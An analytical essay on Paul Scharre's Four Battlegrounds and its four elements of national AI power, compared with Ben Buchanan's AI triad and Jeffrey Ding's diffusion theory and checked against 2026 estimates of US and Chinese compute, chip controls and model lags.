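# Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds: Data, Compute, Talent and Institutions as the Basis of National AI Power

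## Scharre's thesis: four things that decide national AI power

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, is about the competition between countries, above all the United States and China, to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Scharre argues that four things decide national AI power, meaning a country's ability to gain economic, military or political advantage from AI: data, computing hardware, talent, and the institutions that put the other three to use. Ben Buchanan's "AI triad" of 2020 lists algorithms in place of Scharre's talent and institutions, while Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it.

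Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense under Presidents Bush and Obama, where he led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He is now executive vice-president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His earlier book, *Army of None*, dealt with weapons that can pick their own targets. In the review *AI At War*, King (2023), a professor of war studies, reads *Four Battlegrounds* as a retreat from the earlier book's more dramatic forecasts and calls it "a work of political economy". The label is fair, since the book is so concerned with chip factories, immigration rules and government contracts.

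### AI as a general-purpose technology

Scharre classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, improves over time and has uses across the whole economy. Much of his argument depends on this. He told James Lindsay in early 2023, on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, that nations rose and fell during the industrial revolutions according to how fast they industrialised, and that "even the key metrics of power changed". Coal and steel output became more important than ever before, and oil became something countries would fight over.

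He gave figures for this in Foreign Affairs' *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023). In 1790 Europe, China and India had roughly equal shares of the world's manufacturing. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China six and India less than two, and the European powers had used their output to build armies and gain colonies. Scharre expects AI to have effects on a similar scale, though he calls this "a hypothesis".

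Scharre also told Tangalakais-Lippert (2023), in *The Next World Power Will Be the First to Harness the Power*, that the danger lies partly in the spread of China's model of governance, with other governments adopting its surveillance laws and norms along with its cameras. By his count, eighty countries had bought Chinese policing and surveillance technology.

### From three technical inputs to four elements

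Scharre is writing about machine learning. Unlike a conventional autopilot, which follows rules that engineers wrote, a machine-learning system learns patterns from examples in a process called training. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that this kind of AI has "three key technical inputs, data, computing hardware and algorithms". Algorithms here are the procedures by which a system learns. He then drops them from the list because they "are really difficult to control".

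According to CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the programme Scharre directed, researchers publish their methods widely and post trained models online for anyone to download. Any lasting advantage therefore has to come from data or hardware.

Scharre adds that this is "not enough", because someone has to "translate these key technical inputs into useful applications". That takes talent, meaning AI researchers, who are scarce and sought after worldwide, and the institutions that employ them. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, Siddarth's (2023) review in the *Journal of Democracy*, quotes the book as saying that success depends on "transforming the raw elements of data, compute, and talent into practical applications". This phrasing makes it clearer that talent is an input alongside data and compute, and that institutions turn all three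 into applications.

Scharre leaves algorithms out because no country can easily keep them to itself, not because he considers them unimportant. His list therefore covers the advantages one country can keep over another rather than everything that makes AI good. If a company managed to keep its best methods secret, leaving algorithms out would be harder to defend.

In 2018 CNAS named six possible elements of national power in AI, cautioning that it was "hard to know at this point". Four of them reappear in the book. The book treats the fifth, cooperation between government and private companies, as part of institutions. The sixth, a country's willingness to permit uses of AI that privacy or other values might rule out, no longer has its own heading.

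### Data

Machine-learning systems need large numbers of examples, and Scharre thinks a company's user base matters more for this than a nation's. American companies have users around the world. When he spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations, Facebook and YouTube each had over two billion users and WeChat had 1.2 billion, and Chinese companies other than TikTok had struggled to find customers abroad. Many people concluded that China would win on data because it has more internet users than the United States or Europe and its government collects information about them with few restrictions. But Chinese firms don't have the state's freedom to collect data. The Communist Party has regulated consumer privacy quite actively, and Scharre says this is partly because it wants nobody else to have its powers of spying.

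He also argues that data is "not a fungible asset". Barrels of refined oil are largely interchangeable, but pictures of Chinese faces do little to help a system recognise other faces, and nothing to help it fly a fighter aircraft. If data for one use rarely serves another, Facebook's two billion users are also weak evidence of an American lead. China's supposed data advantage is therefore doubtful, but no other country clearly has one.

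Some reviewers came away with the opposite impression. Siddarth writes that in Scharre's account China "collects and can utilize far more data" than the West, and King makes the same point by citing China's 900 million internet users. Scharre agrees that China has more users and that its government can collect data more freely, but he denies that these are "the right metrics". Siddarth herself reports a few paragraphs later that Scharre puts quality above quantity and notes that Chinese companies face stricter privacy rules than American ones. Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

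### Compute

Compute is the hardware, mainly advanced chips in data centres, used to train and run AI systems. Scharre said in 2023 that models like ChatGPT used thousands of graphics processing units, chips suited to doing many calculations at once, for weeks at a time. China imported over $400 billion of chips a year and made none of the most advanced ones. Scharre calls China "a backwater in chip production" in a line of the book that King quotes.

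The United States made none of the most advanced chips either. Its lead rests on choke points, steps in production that only a few suppliers can perform. Taiwan made 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, but with American technology. American, Japanese and Dutch firms held 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and one Dutch company, ASML, had a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. A government that controls such a step can cut off everyone further down the chain. Washington did this to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020 and crippled its 5G business. In October 2022 the Biden administration went further and imposed export controls on China as a whole, limiting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

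This is the basis for Scharre's boldest prediction. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that without the hardware, "China simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability". The claim is about frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, not economic growth or military strength. It also depended on the three equipment-making countries staying together, and when Lindsay asked about smuggling and about China catching up, Scharre called the matter "an open question".

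### Talent

China produces more of the researchers who publish at leading AI conferences than any other country, but Scharre thinks the United States gets most of the benefit. In *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*, an essay for *Time*, Scharre (2023) reports that over half of China's best undergraduates in the field go to America for graduate school, and that over 90 per cent of those who take a doctorate there stay on. The United States, with 330 million people, cannot match China's 1.4 billion with home-grown talent alone, but it can by recruiting from all eight billion people in the world. In *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, a review for a US military journal, Hoffman (2023) calls talent "the most precious asset" of the four.

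Beijing has tried to reverse the flow of talent, with over 200 recruitment programmes aimed at an estimated 400,000 Chinese scientists abroad. Scharre accepts that some of this recruitment crosses into espionage, and he would respond with investigations and tighter visa screening. But the American lead in talent depends on thousands of people's decisions to move to the United States and stay there, and either government could change those decisions. He agreed with Lindsay that this was "a real threat", and said that cutting off the flow would be one of the biggest mistakes the United States could make.

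### Institutions

Institutions, in Scharre's sense, are the firms, ministries and armed forces that turn data, compute and talent into useful applications. In its description of the book, CNAS calls them "maybe the most critical" of the four. The evidence is historical, and the main example is the aircraft carrier.

Americans invented the aeroplane, but by the Second World War this gave them no meaningful advantage because every great power had aircraft. Britain invented the aircraft carrier with HMS *Furious*. According to CNAS, the Royal Navy already led the world in battleships, so it saw the carrier as a platform for planes that would spot targets for them. Competition in the Pacific led the United States and Japan to recognise it as a floating airfield, and within a generation the battleship had lost its dominance. Scharre himself puts more blame on "bureaucratic and cultural squabbles"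 inside the British military. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (October 2025), he described the case as "primarily a technology adoption problem, not a technology creation problem".

The carrier example is good evidence that adoption can decide the outcome when everybody has the technology, and Scharre himself notes that Britain "had access to the same technology". It is much weaker evidence for cases where one side can withhold the crucial input, which is the situation he describes with chips.

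Scharre judged that the United States and China were evenly placed in 2023. AI comes from commercial companies in both countries, so both armed forces have to bring it in from outside, whereas stealth aircraft came from secret defence laboratories, which gave the Pentagon a long head start. The United States created the Defense Innovation Unit to bring in commercial technology, and China built something similar in Shenzhen. In 2018, CNAS had given China "a significant edge" in coordinating public and private efforts.

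### The case against full decoupling

Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States "can't do everything", so it should concentrate on hardware and talent, where it has a large advantage over China. That means allowing more high-skilled immigration, keeping some leading-edge chipmaking at home and holding on to the choke points, without trying to compete over every kind of chip.

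It also means keeping some ties with China. Scharre objects to decoupling, the severing of technological links between the two countries, because he thinks several of those links favour America. In *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (Foreign Policy, 2023), he called the October 2022 controls "a mistake". He argued that by denying China chips now, Washington was giving up its long-term leverage over Chinese AI and hastening China's drive to make its own chips.

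In his *Time* essay, Scharre explains how this would happen. A market worth $400 billion a year gives foreign suppliers a strong reason to stop using American technology in their products. Chinese data centres turn to domestic chipmakers as the more reliable source, which strengthens those firms. The controls also cover more products over time, because the legal threshold stays fixed while chips improve. Scharre would have continued sales to Chinese commercial companies, refused military buyers and those involved in human rights abuses, and kept a general cut-off in reserve.

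Scharre approved of the limits on chipmaking tools but had "some concerns about the chip restrictions themselves". This position is coherent because a country that can buy chips but cannot make them stays dependent. The harder problem is telling commercial buyers from military ones in China, whose policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to share technology between them. Scharre thinks Washington exaggerates this danger, but the essay doesn't explain how a seller would enforce the distinction.

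### The four elements as a theory

Scharre's central claim, as King quotes it, is that nations that lead in the four battlegrounds "will have a major advantage in AI power". He doesn't weight the four, give a rule for trading one against another, or name a single measure of success. He therefore offers little help in judging whether selling chips to China would be a good trade, which depends on how much losing some of the lead in frontier models now matters compared with gaining leverage later.

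Scharre's verdicts on the four factors are not enough to establish how the United States and China compare overall. In 2023 he put the United States well ahead on compute and talent, with no clear leader on data and the two countries level on institutions. Those verdicts suggest a comfortable American lead, but in the same interview he said that China was often only months behind and might, on many measures, overtake the United States within a decade. A profile by WashU, where Scharre studied, reported that the book finds parity between the two. Any of these overall assessments could be right.

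How much each of the four matters probably depends on the outcome being measured. Compute clearly matters a great deal for building frontier models. For military strength, Scharre puts institutions far ahead. He told Rodriguez that a one-year lead among AI laboratories "means nothing" if the US military is five or ten years behind in adopting what they make. But institutions are also the hardest of the four to measure, and his reviewers disagree about what the word covers, which makes it easy to say afterwards that any winner had better institutions. King takes the word to mean "tech companies". Hoffman focuses on the Pentagon's purchasing bureaucracy. Siddarth includes universities and international forums, and complains that Scharre neglects the concentration of AI in a few private firms.

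An unsympathetic *Book review* on the forum LessWrong begins by objecting to the title, arguing that data, compute, talent and institutions are resources, not battlegrounds. The objection is fair for data and institutions, which each country mostly builds for itself. But countries do fight over chips and researchers, since one government can deny chips to another and a scientist who settles in California is lost to China.

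The reviewer's more serious complaint is that Scharre "sees much slower change in AI capabilities" than the reviewer does, and treats AI as a tool of war without asking what happens when it can do jobs that now need people. Because the reviewer expects faster progress, the review weights the elements differently. It estimates that chip restrictions would matter more than military adoption within three to five years, and that advances in the basic technology would matter more after that. In 2025 Scharre still held to his slower timetable, at least for the battlefield, and expected the shift to swarms of cooperating drones to take several decades. If AI systems take over much of the work of AI researchers, compute will in effect substitute for talent, and the two will no longer be separate elements.

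Scharre can defend not weighting the four elements against each other on the grounds that he was not writing a theory. He told WashU that he meant the book as "a blueprint for how the U.S. can maintain a leadership position". A blueprint can omit those weights if it names things a government can act on, and his names visas, export licences and the Pentagon's purchasing rules. Even so, Levenson (2024), in *A Review of Four Battlegrounds, Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that professionals would find many good points "only touched upon". Scharre also gives priority to protecting the advantages that the rival cannot match. But this rule ranks the elements by the size of the American lead, not by how much each adds to national power. An official with a limited budget would need the weights to choose between defending the lead in chips and repairing the institutions that may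 matter most.

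## Two other accounts: Buchanan's AI triad and Ding's case for diffusion

Ben Buchanan and Jeffrey Ding both say more than Scharre about what matters most. In 2020 Buchanan singled out compute. Ding thinks economic growth depends more on how widely a country uses a technology than on who invents it. Buchanan is mainly concerned with building AI systems and Ding with what an economy does with them afterwards, so their accounts don't directly compete.

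### Three inputs to a machine-learning system

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published Buchanan's paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* in 2020, while he was there. He later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. He wrote the paper for policymakers who needed to understand AI without becoming engineers. It sums up the subject in one sentence: machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". Computing power, algorithms and data make up the AI triad. Computer scientists had long divided the field this way, and Buchanan applied the division to policy.

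His example is GPT-3, a text generator from the American company OpenAI. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. Their algorithm had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It trained for days on powerful computers, learning to predict the next word in a sentence. GPT-3 could then continue a news report or a poem, and 88 per cent of readers thought a human had written some of its text.

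Each input has its own policy tools. People write algorithms, so a government that wants better ones turns to visas and education. Data policy covers who may collect and share data. Compute consists of physical goods from a handful of suppliers, which makes it the natural target for export controls. Officials will therefore focus on immigration law or chip licences depending on which input they think matters most.

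The paper does not settle that ranking. In Buchanan's account, the three inputs "work in combination", and GPT-3 would not have existed if any one had been missing. It makes more sense to rank the inputs by which is scarcest at a given time, or easiest to deny to a rival, and that ranking can change as the technology does.

### Why Buchanan singled out compute

Buchanan did take a side in an article for Foreign Affairs the same year, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He wrote that politicians often compared data to oil and paid close attention to algorithms, but treated compute as "a boring commodity". He thought this was partly because few people know how fast their laptop's processor is, only that it is fast enough.

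AI developers could not be so relaxed. OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train the leading systems grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the basic power of the best chips doubles every two years, explains only an eightfold rise over six years. Buchanan attributes the rest to using many chips at once and to designing chips specifically for machine learning, both of which raise costs. A new chip factory cost more than $20 billion, and the price was doubling every four years.

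The rising cost and difficulty of chipmaking favoured countries already in the business. American firms dominated chip design software, while the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China had been trying to catch up, on and off, since 1977, and in 2014 it set up a national fund, aiming to meet 80 per cent of its own demand by 2030. China still imported 84 per cent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the rest there, so Chinese firms supplied only about 8 per cent.

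Buchanan concluded that the United States and its allies had a "structural advantage" in computing power, whereas China did well on data and algorithms. He rates China's data more highly than Scharre does, who doubts that a large population's data is much use for other purposes. Having most of the chips gives a country the means to train strong models and to stop others from doing so. Buchanan is assessing these capabilities rather than military or economic success.

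He was cautious about using that power. Washington could slow Chinese AI for a time and keep China reliant on existing producers by limiting sales of chips or chipmaking equipment. But he warned that controls "might well have diminishing marginal returns", since Chinese chipmakers freed from Western competition could grow stronger in the long run. He thought restricting equipment was safer than restricting chips, because China was less likely to be able to build the equipment itself. He also thought the window for acting was probably closing.

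This is close to the objection Scharre raised in 2023, after the controls were in place. Both men preferred limits on tools to limits on chips, for much the same reason. So even if compute is the most important input, whether a government should cut off the supply also depends on how fast the other side can replace it.

### What Scharre changes

Scharre's list keeps data and compute, drops algorithms as a separate element, and adds talent and institutions. Buchanan's triad already covers talent under algorithms, since his tools for improving algorithms are ways to train and attract people. Scharre lists talent separately because a government can influence where researchers live more easily than it can keep a published method from spreading abroad.

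Scharre lists talent and institutions in place of the algorithms in Buchanan's triad, so his list does not directly capture the advantage a laboratory gains by keeping a much better training method secret.

Adding institutions is the larger change. The triad describes what goes into a model, so on its own it can predict who will be able to build strong models, but not who will gain from them. Two countries with identical models would be equal under the triad, even if only one had hospitals, factories and an army that knew how to use them. Scharre would consider that country more powerful.

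This is hardly an oversight, since Buchanan set out to explain how machine learning works. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he said that an American lead in compute would lose its value without adoption inside government, among other things. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* similarly combines the two ideas, urging American policymakers to support frontier research and to help firms, schools and government offices use the results. The argument for helping them comes largely from Ding.

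### Innovation and diffusion

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, distinguishes two abilities that most assessments of technological power conflate. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to introduce new technologies first, and diffusion capacity is its ability to spread new technologies through its own economy, wherever they were invented. A country whose diffusion capacity is well below its innovation capacity has what he calls a diffusion deficit, and anyone who judges it by its inventions will overestimate its technological power.

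In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Ding (2023) accepts that countries good at inventing technologies are usually good at spreading them too. The country that pioneers a technique has a head start in using it, and much practical knowledge is never written down, which makes foreign inventions hard to absorb. But openness to trade, the skills of the workforce and the links between universities and businesses also affect how fast a technology spreads. A country that is weak in these areas can excel at invention and still grow slowly.

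Ding cites an estimate that 93 per cent of the productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study found that measures of how widely information about new products circulated tracked later productivity better than research spending and patents did. Both findings support giving diffusion more weight, though invention is still necessary because the knowledge that countries import has to come from somewhere. Ding objects to how little attention diffusion gets relative to innovation. The commission's own 2022 report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice.

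Ding's historical cases are countries whose scientific strength did not match their ability to adopt technology. In the late nineteenth century, the United States was weak in science but strong in adoption. Germany led in chemicals and other countries had better research centres, but American manufacturers spread interchangeable parts (standard components that fit together without adjustment by hand) across industries, including sewing machines and bicycles. By 1914 the US economy had overtaken Britain's in productivity as well as size.

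The postwar Soviet Union had the opposite problem. Ding told the podcast ChinaTalk that it did very well on the usual measures, such as research spending and the number of science doctorates, and managed great state projects like the Sputnik satellite. But it lacked a way for new methods to spread between enterprises, because planners made the decisions. A 1969 CIA report also found that the country lacked what Ding calls "fast-acting, biological processes of diffusion". He argues that this left the Soviet economy badly placed to adopt computers on a large scale, and that stagnant productivity and eventually collapse followed.

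The CIA's judgement carries some weight because the agency made it without hindsight, two decades before the Soviet collapse. But the judgement doesn't show how much of the Soviet decline slow diffusion caused. Central planning also distorted prices, investment and the supply of goods, and these distortions would have held back growth even if new techniques had spread quickly.

### The test on China

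To find out whether China has the same problem, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted the indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion. Innovation included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, while diffusion included links between universities and businesses. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group, so a lower number is better.

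| Average world rank, 2020 | Innovation | Diffusion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China is less than two places behind the United States on innovation and about 20 behind on diffusion. Ding also looked at the International Telecommunication Union's index of access to information technology and its use, in which China ranked 83rd, 67 places below the United States. He found that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and factory software, though he regards mobile payments and high-speed rail as exceptions.

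Average ranks are a crude measure. A gap of 20 places may separate countries whose underlying scores are close, and averaging gives every indicator the same weight, even if it has little to do with growth. Sorting the indicators into those that measure invention and those that measure the spread of new methods also takes judgement, since close ties between universities and companies help with both.

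A country's size and income probably affect the result as well. Any large country can score well on a test of its best three universities or firms, however weak the others are. Measures of ordinary businesses and households favour rich countries, including small ones. A big middle-income country would therefore tend to show a diffusion deficit on this test. The United States drops too, by 15 places. Comparing the two countries is more informative than looking at China's drop alone, but it doesn't remove the effect of income.

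A country that ranks low today may still be adopting technology quickly. Ding acknowledges the "advantages of backwardness", which sometimes let latecomers adopt a technology faster than the countries that pioneered it. An index for a single year measures how far a technology has spread, whereas his theory depends on how fast it is spreading. The data also predate ChatGPT. In an essay for the China Leadership Monitor, Ding inferred an "AI implementation gap" from China's record with earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled practitioners. That inference is reasonable only if AI spreads much as cloud computing and factory software did.

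### Ordinary engineers

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) explains what makes diffusion fast. A general-purpose technology raises productivity only after many industries have adapted to it. Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity until their owners replaced the central steam engine and its shafts and belts with a separate motor for each machine. Every industry needs people to work out such changes, and there are too few famous inventors to do it. Ding therefore looks at how many ordinary engineers a country trains and how well they are connected to researchers and businesses.

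Ding traces this through three industrial revolutions. Britain's advantage in the first came more from the technical literacy of its machinists and mechanics than from James Watt. In the second, American land-grant universities taught practical mechanical engineering across the country. In the third, Japan won a large share of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and reached about 90 per cent of American productivity before stalling in the 1990s. He argues that Japan's rigid university system trained too few software engineers to spread computers through the whole economy, while American universities expanded computer science quickly and attracted students from abroad. He concedes that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part.

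Japan is the most useful of these cases because it contradicts a clear prediction of the rival theory. If dominance in the most advanced industries were enough, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make this point in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable on the book. They would still like Ding to specify in advance which arrangements for training engineers will work, rather than infer this from the countries that succeeded.

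Daniel Drezner, another contributor, objects that the theory is "purely retrospective", because nobody can be sure which technology is general-purpose until it has spread. This worry is less serious for AI, since Scharre and Ding both consider it general-purpose. Drezner's other objection is harder to answer. If the gains take decades to arrive, a government has little incentive to pay for them now, and the book barely covers the politics of getting it to do so. Ding told ChinaTalk that earlier technologies often needed four or five decades.

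Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, might replace workers so quickly that it becomes the main driver of its own diffusion. If AI systems can adapt themselves to a hospital or a factory, a country will need fewer engineers to do that work, and the mechanism Ding found in steam, electricity and computing will matter less. His conclusion that wide adoption brings growth could still hold, but his forecast of which country adopts faster would lose its main support.

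That forecast rests on thin evidence about ordinary engineers. Ding counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China for 2020 and 2021. This is a sensible check on claims based only on the number of Chinese computer science graduates. But it measures where research happens, and a college can train competent engineers without publishing anything.

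### Diffusion capacity and Scharre's institutions

Diffusion capacity and Scharre's institutions both concern what happens after someone invents a technology. Scharre's example of the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented and others used better, would fit easily into Ding's argument. The two ideas differ mostly in the organisations they cover. Scharre usually means large ones, above all the armed forces and their suppliers, while Ding focuses on the small and medium-sized firms that, in his view, drive most productivity growth. A country could do well on one and badly on the other, for example if its shops and factories adopted AI within a few years while its defence ministry took a decade to procure it.

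Scharre and Ding also mean different people by "talent." Scharre wants to attract scarce researchers from around the world. Ding's recommendations include two-year community colleges and advisory services to help small businesses use AI. He thinks widening the pool of AI workers may matter at least as much as producing the best experts. A government can pursue both approaches, but they compete for money and attention, and the choice between them depends on whether it wants a better model or a more productive economy.

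Ding told the commission that his argument concerns a country's ability to sustain faster growth than its rivals. He said it has "less bearing" on military power, prestige and control over supply chains, where it may be right to put innovation first. Ding (2023) repeated this limit for AI in testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee that September. He still considers growth the most important outcome in the long run, because a rich country can convert its wealth into weapons and influence. He adds that diffusion can also matter in war, because an army that is first to field a new system may be slow to spread it through its own units.

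Because of this limit, Ding's argument cannot show that export controls are pointless. He sets aside control of supply chains, among other things, and that control is the source of the leverage Buchanan and Scharre see in chips.

### What each author predicted

Scharre, Buchanan and Ding all expected the United States to have an advantage over China, but in different areas and for different reasons. Buchanan's 2020 forecast was about the means of building AI. He thought the United States and its allies could keep their lead in compute if they acted in time, and that China would remain dependent on foreign suppliers for a while, but perhaps not permanently.

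Scharre's boldest prediction was that China could not compete in frontier models without advanced hardware. He was much less sure how the overall contest would turn out.

Ding's prediction was about growth. In his 2023 testimony he said that the American lead in science and technology "should endure", and advised Congress to "keep calm". In his book he judges the United States "better positioned" to train the workforce that AI requires, and he considers China far less likely to sustain its economic rise than its patents and publications suggest. A Chinese model that matched the best American ones would count against Scharre's prediction, and against Buchanan's if China had trained it on its own chips. It would be only weak evidence against Ding's. There would be stronger evidence against his if Chinese firms put AI to productive use faster than American firms.

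## Do chips, data and talent decide who builds the best AI?

In late 2026 the United States had about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models were only six to nine months ahead. The China analyst Dan Wang gives both figures in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). The American lead in models has lasted, but if inputs decided who builds the best AI, such a large lead in compute, the input that Buchanan singled out, should have produced a clearer one.

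### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports the estimate in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI used customs records, which can show where the chips go because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. In the first half of 2026 the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent. China had 18 per cent of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

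Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total capacity at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses a ratio of nine to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, and starts from a ratio of six to one.

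Rented compute is the largest unknown, because customs records show where a chip went but not who is using it. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* measures capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used American AI chip. It estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million of these units, out of 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. If China owns a tenth of the 20 million, even the lower figure would add a third to its supply and cut the American lead to a little over five to one. The upper figure would erase the lead, though nothing suggests that renting has reached that scale.

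### How far behind Chinese models are

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, put the lag at seven months on an Epoch AI index of model capabilities in its report *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

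Test scores make the gap look smaller. The web page *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work, especially if the best models are all close to the top of the scale. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies hold back, so the American lead may be larger than the published one. Lohn pointed out that outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos, an American model that had alarmed security experts.

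In July 2025, CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* forecast that the gap in capability between American and Chinese models should widen as export controls took effect. The best-known comparison then was between OpenAI's o1 and R1, a model of similar ability that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a little over four months after o1. A later lag of six to nine months is consistent with the forecast, but the evidence is weak because the four-month figure comes from a single pair of models.

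Scharre's prediction that China "simply can't compete" without advanced hardware was too strong, because a country whose models are half a year behind is still competing. A more modest version of the claim still holds, which is that the side with less compute can follow closely but struggles to get ahead.

### Why the lead is only months long

Part of the answer is that companies, not countries, train models, and several American companies share the national total. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, much less than the national advantage of nine to one. According to RAND, even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. China can therefore gather enough chips to train a model that matches the best, but it can then run fewer experiments, serve fewer users and support fewer rival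 companies.

The lag also depends on how fast the whole field improves. CNAS reported that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with 3.5 times less compute than its rival could match the rival's current model in about fourteen months through better methods alone. If its own compute also doubled every year, it would need about nine months. The doubling is an assumption, but nine months is close to the lag Wang reports. The calculation doesn't involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

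The calculation holds only if Chinese engineers learn better methods about as quickly as American ones. Scharre left algorithms off his list because he expected this, and CNAS mentions that methods also spread through informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties, which are even harder to police than published papers. Chinese laboratories have also had good reason to make their own models more efficient. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described their work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory and computation. The Chinese company Moonshot AI designed its Kimi-K2-Thinking model to run on four-bit numbers. American laboratories use quantization too, but Chan thinks efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

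The effect of distillation is harder to estimate. Lohn reports that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of training copies on the outputs of American models. The America First Policy Institute argues that China's steady lag of a few months is also evidence of distillation, because that is about how long it would take to distil a new American model and release the result. But the calculation above would also produce a steady lag if the ratio of compute and the pace of improvement stayed roughly constant, so the lag can't show how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

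If China smuggles or rents chips on a large scale, the hardware gap was never as wide as the official numbers imply. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, takes the difference as a likely sign of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but this mismatch is large, and smugglers had reason to use the route.

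The American lead over China is probably short mainly because American compute is divided among several companies and training costs are falling quickly. Together, these predict a lag of about the right length. Distillation may have shortened the lead further. The American laboratories' recent crackdown on distillation might have helped show how much it contributed, but *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Washington and the laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

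### What the chip controls achieved

Buchanan helped design the October 2022 controls, and in a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk he said the reasoning behind them had held up well. He regretted that they did not go further. He would have used American legal powers over foreign-made goods to ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China outright, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, years earlier. In 2020 he had warned about diminishing returns, but now he wished for "even more, even faster". He was judging his own policy, and he said he does some advising for Anthropic, which favours tighter controls.

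The figures on compute support Scharre's main point. China's share is small, its chips are weaker than average, and the American share of new supply is rising. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but he changed his mind, partly because the gap in compute keeps growing.

Scharre had expected limits on equipment to keep China out of advanced chipmaking, but they have only slowed its progress. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than the leading factories do, and the chips perform worse. SMIC has no access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Even so, Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI judged this too few to train models at the largest scale, because many chips were defective and the supply was scattered among developers. Wang thinks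 Chinese chips have improved tremendously but need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

However, this was not a clean test of equipment limits. Buchanan's interviewer cited a chart in which exports of chipmaking equipment roughly doubled after the controls began. Chinese factories may be making some of their chips today on machines that a stricter rule would have kept out.

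Scharre also expected limits on chips to push China towards independence, and good evidence supports this. Washington loosened its chip controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn explains that Beijing prefers to build up its own suppliers, even if that means shortages. Huawei, which Washington once tried to cripple, is now central to Chinese AI, according to a *New York Times* report that Parekh cites.

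Beijing's refusal to buy also weakens Scharre's case for selling chips to keep China dependent, because a seller gains no leverage over a country that won't buy. The controls are not the only reason for that refusal, since China had set up its national chip fund in 2014, before they were imposed.

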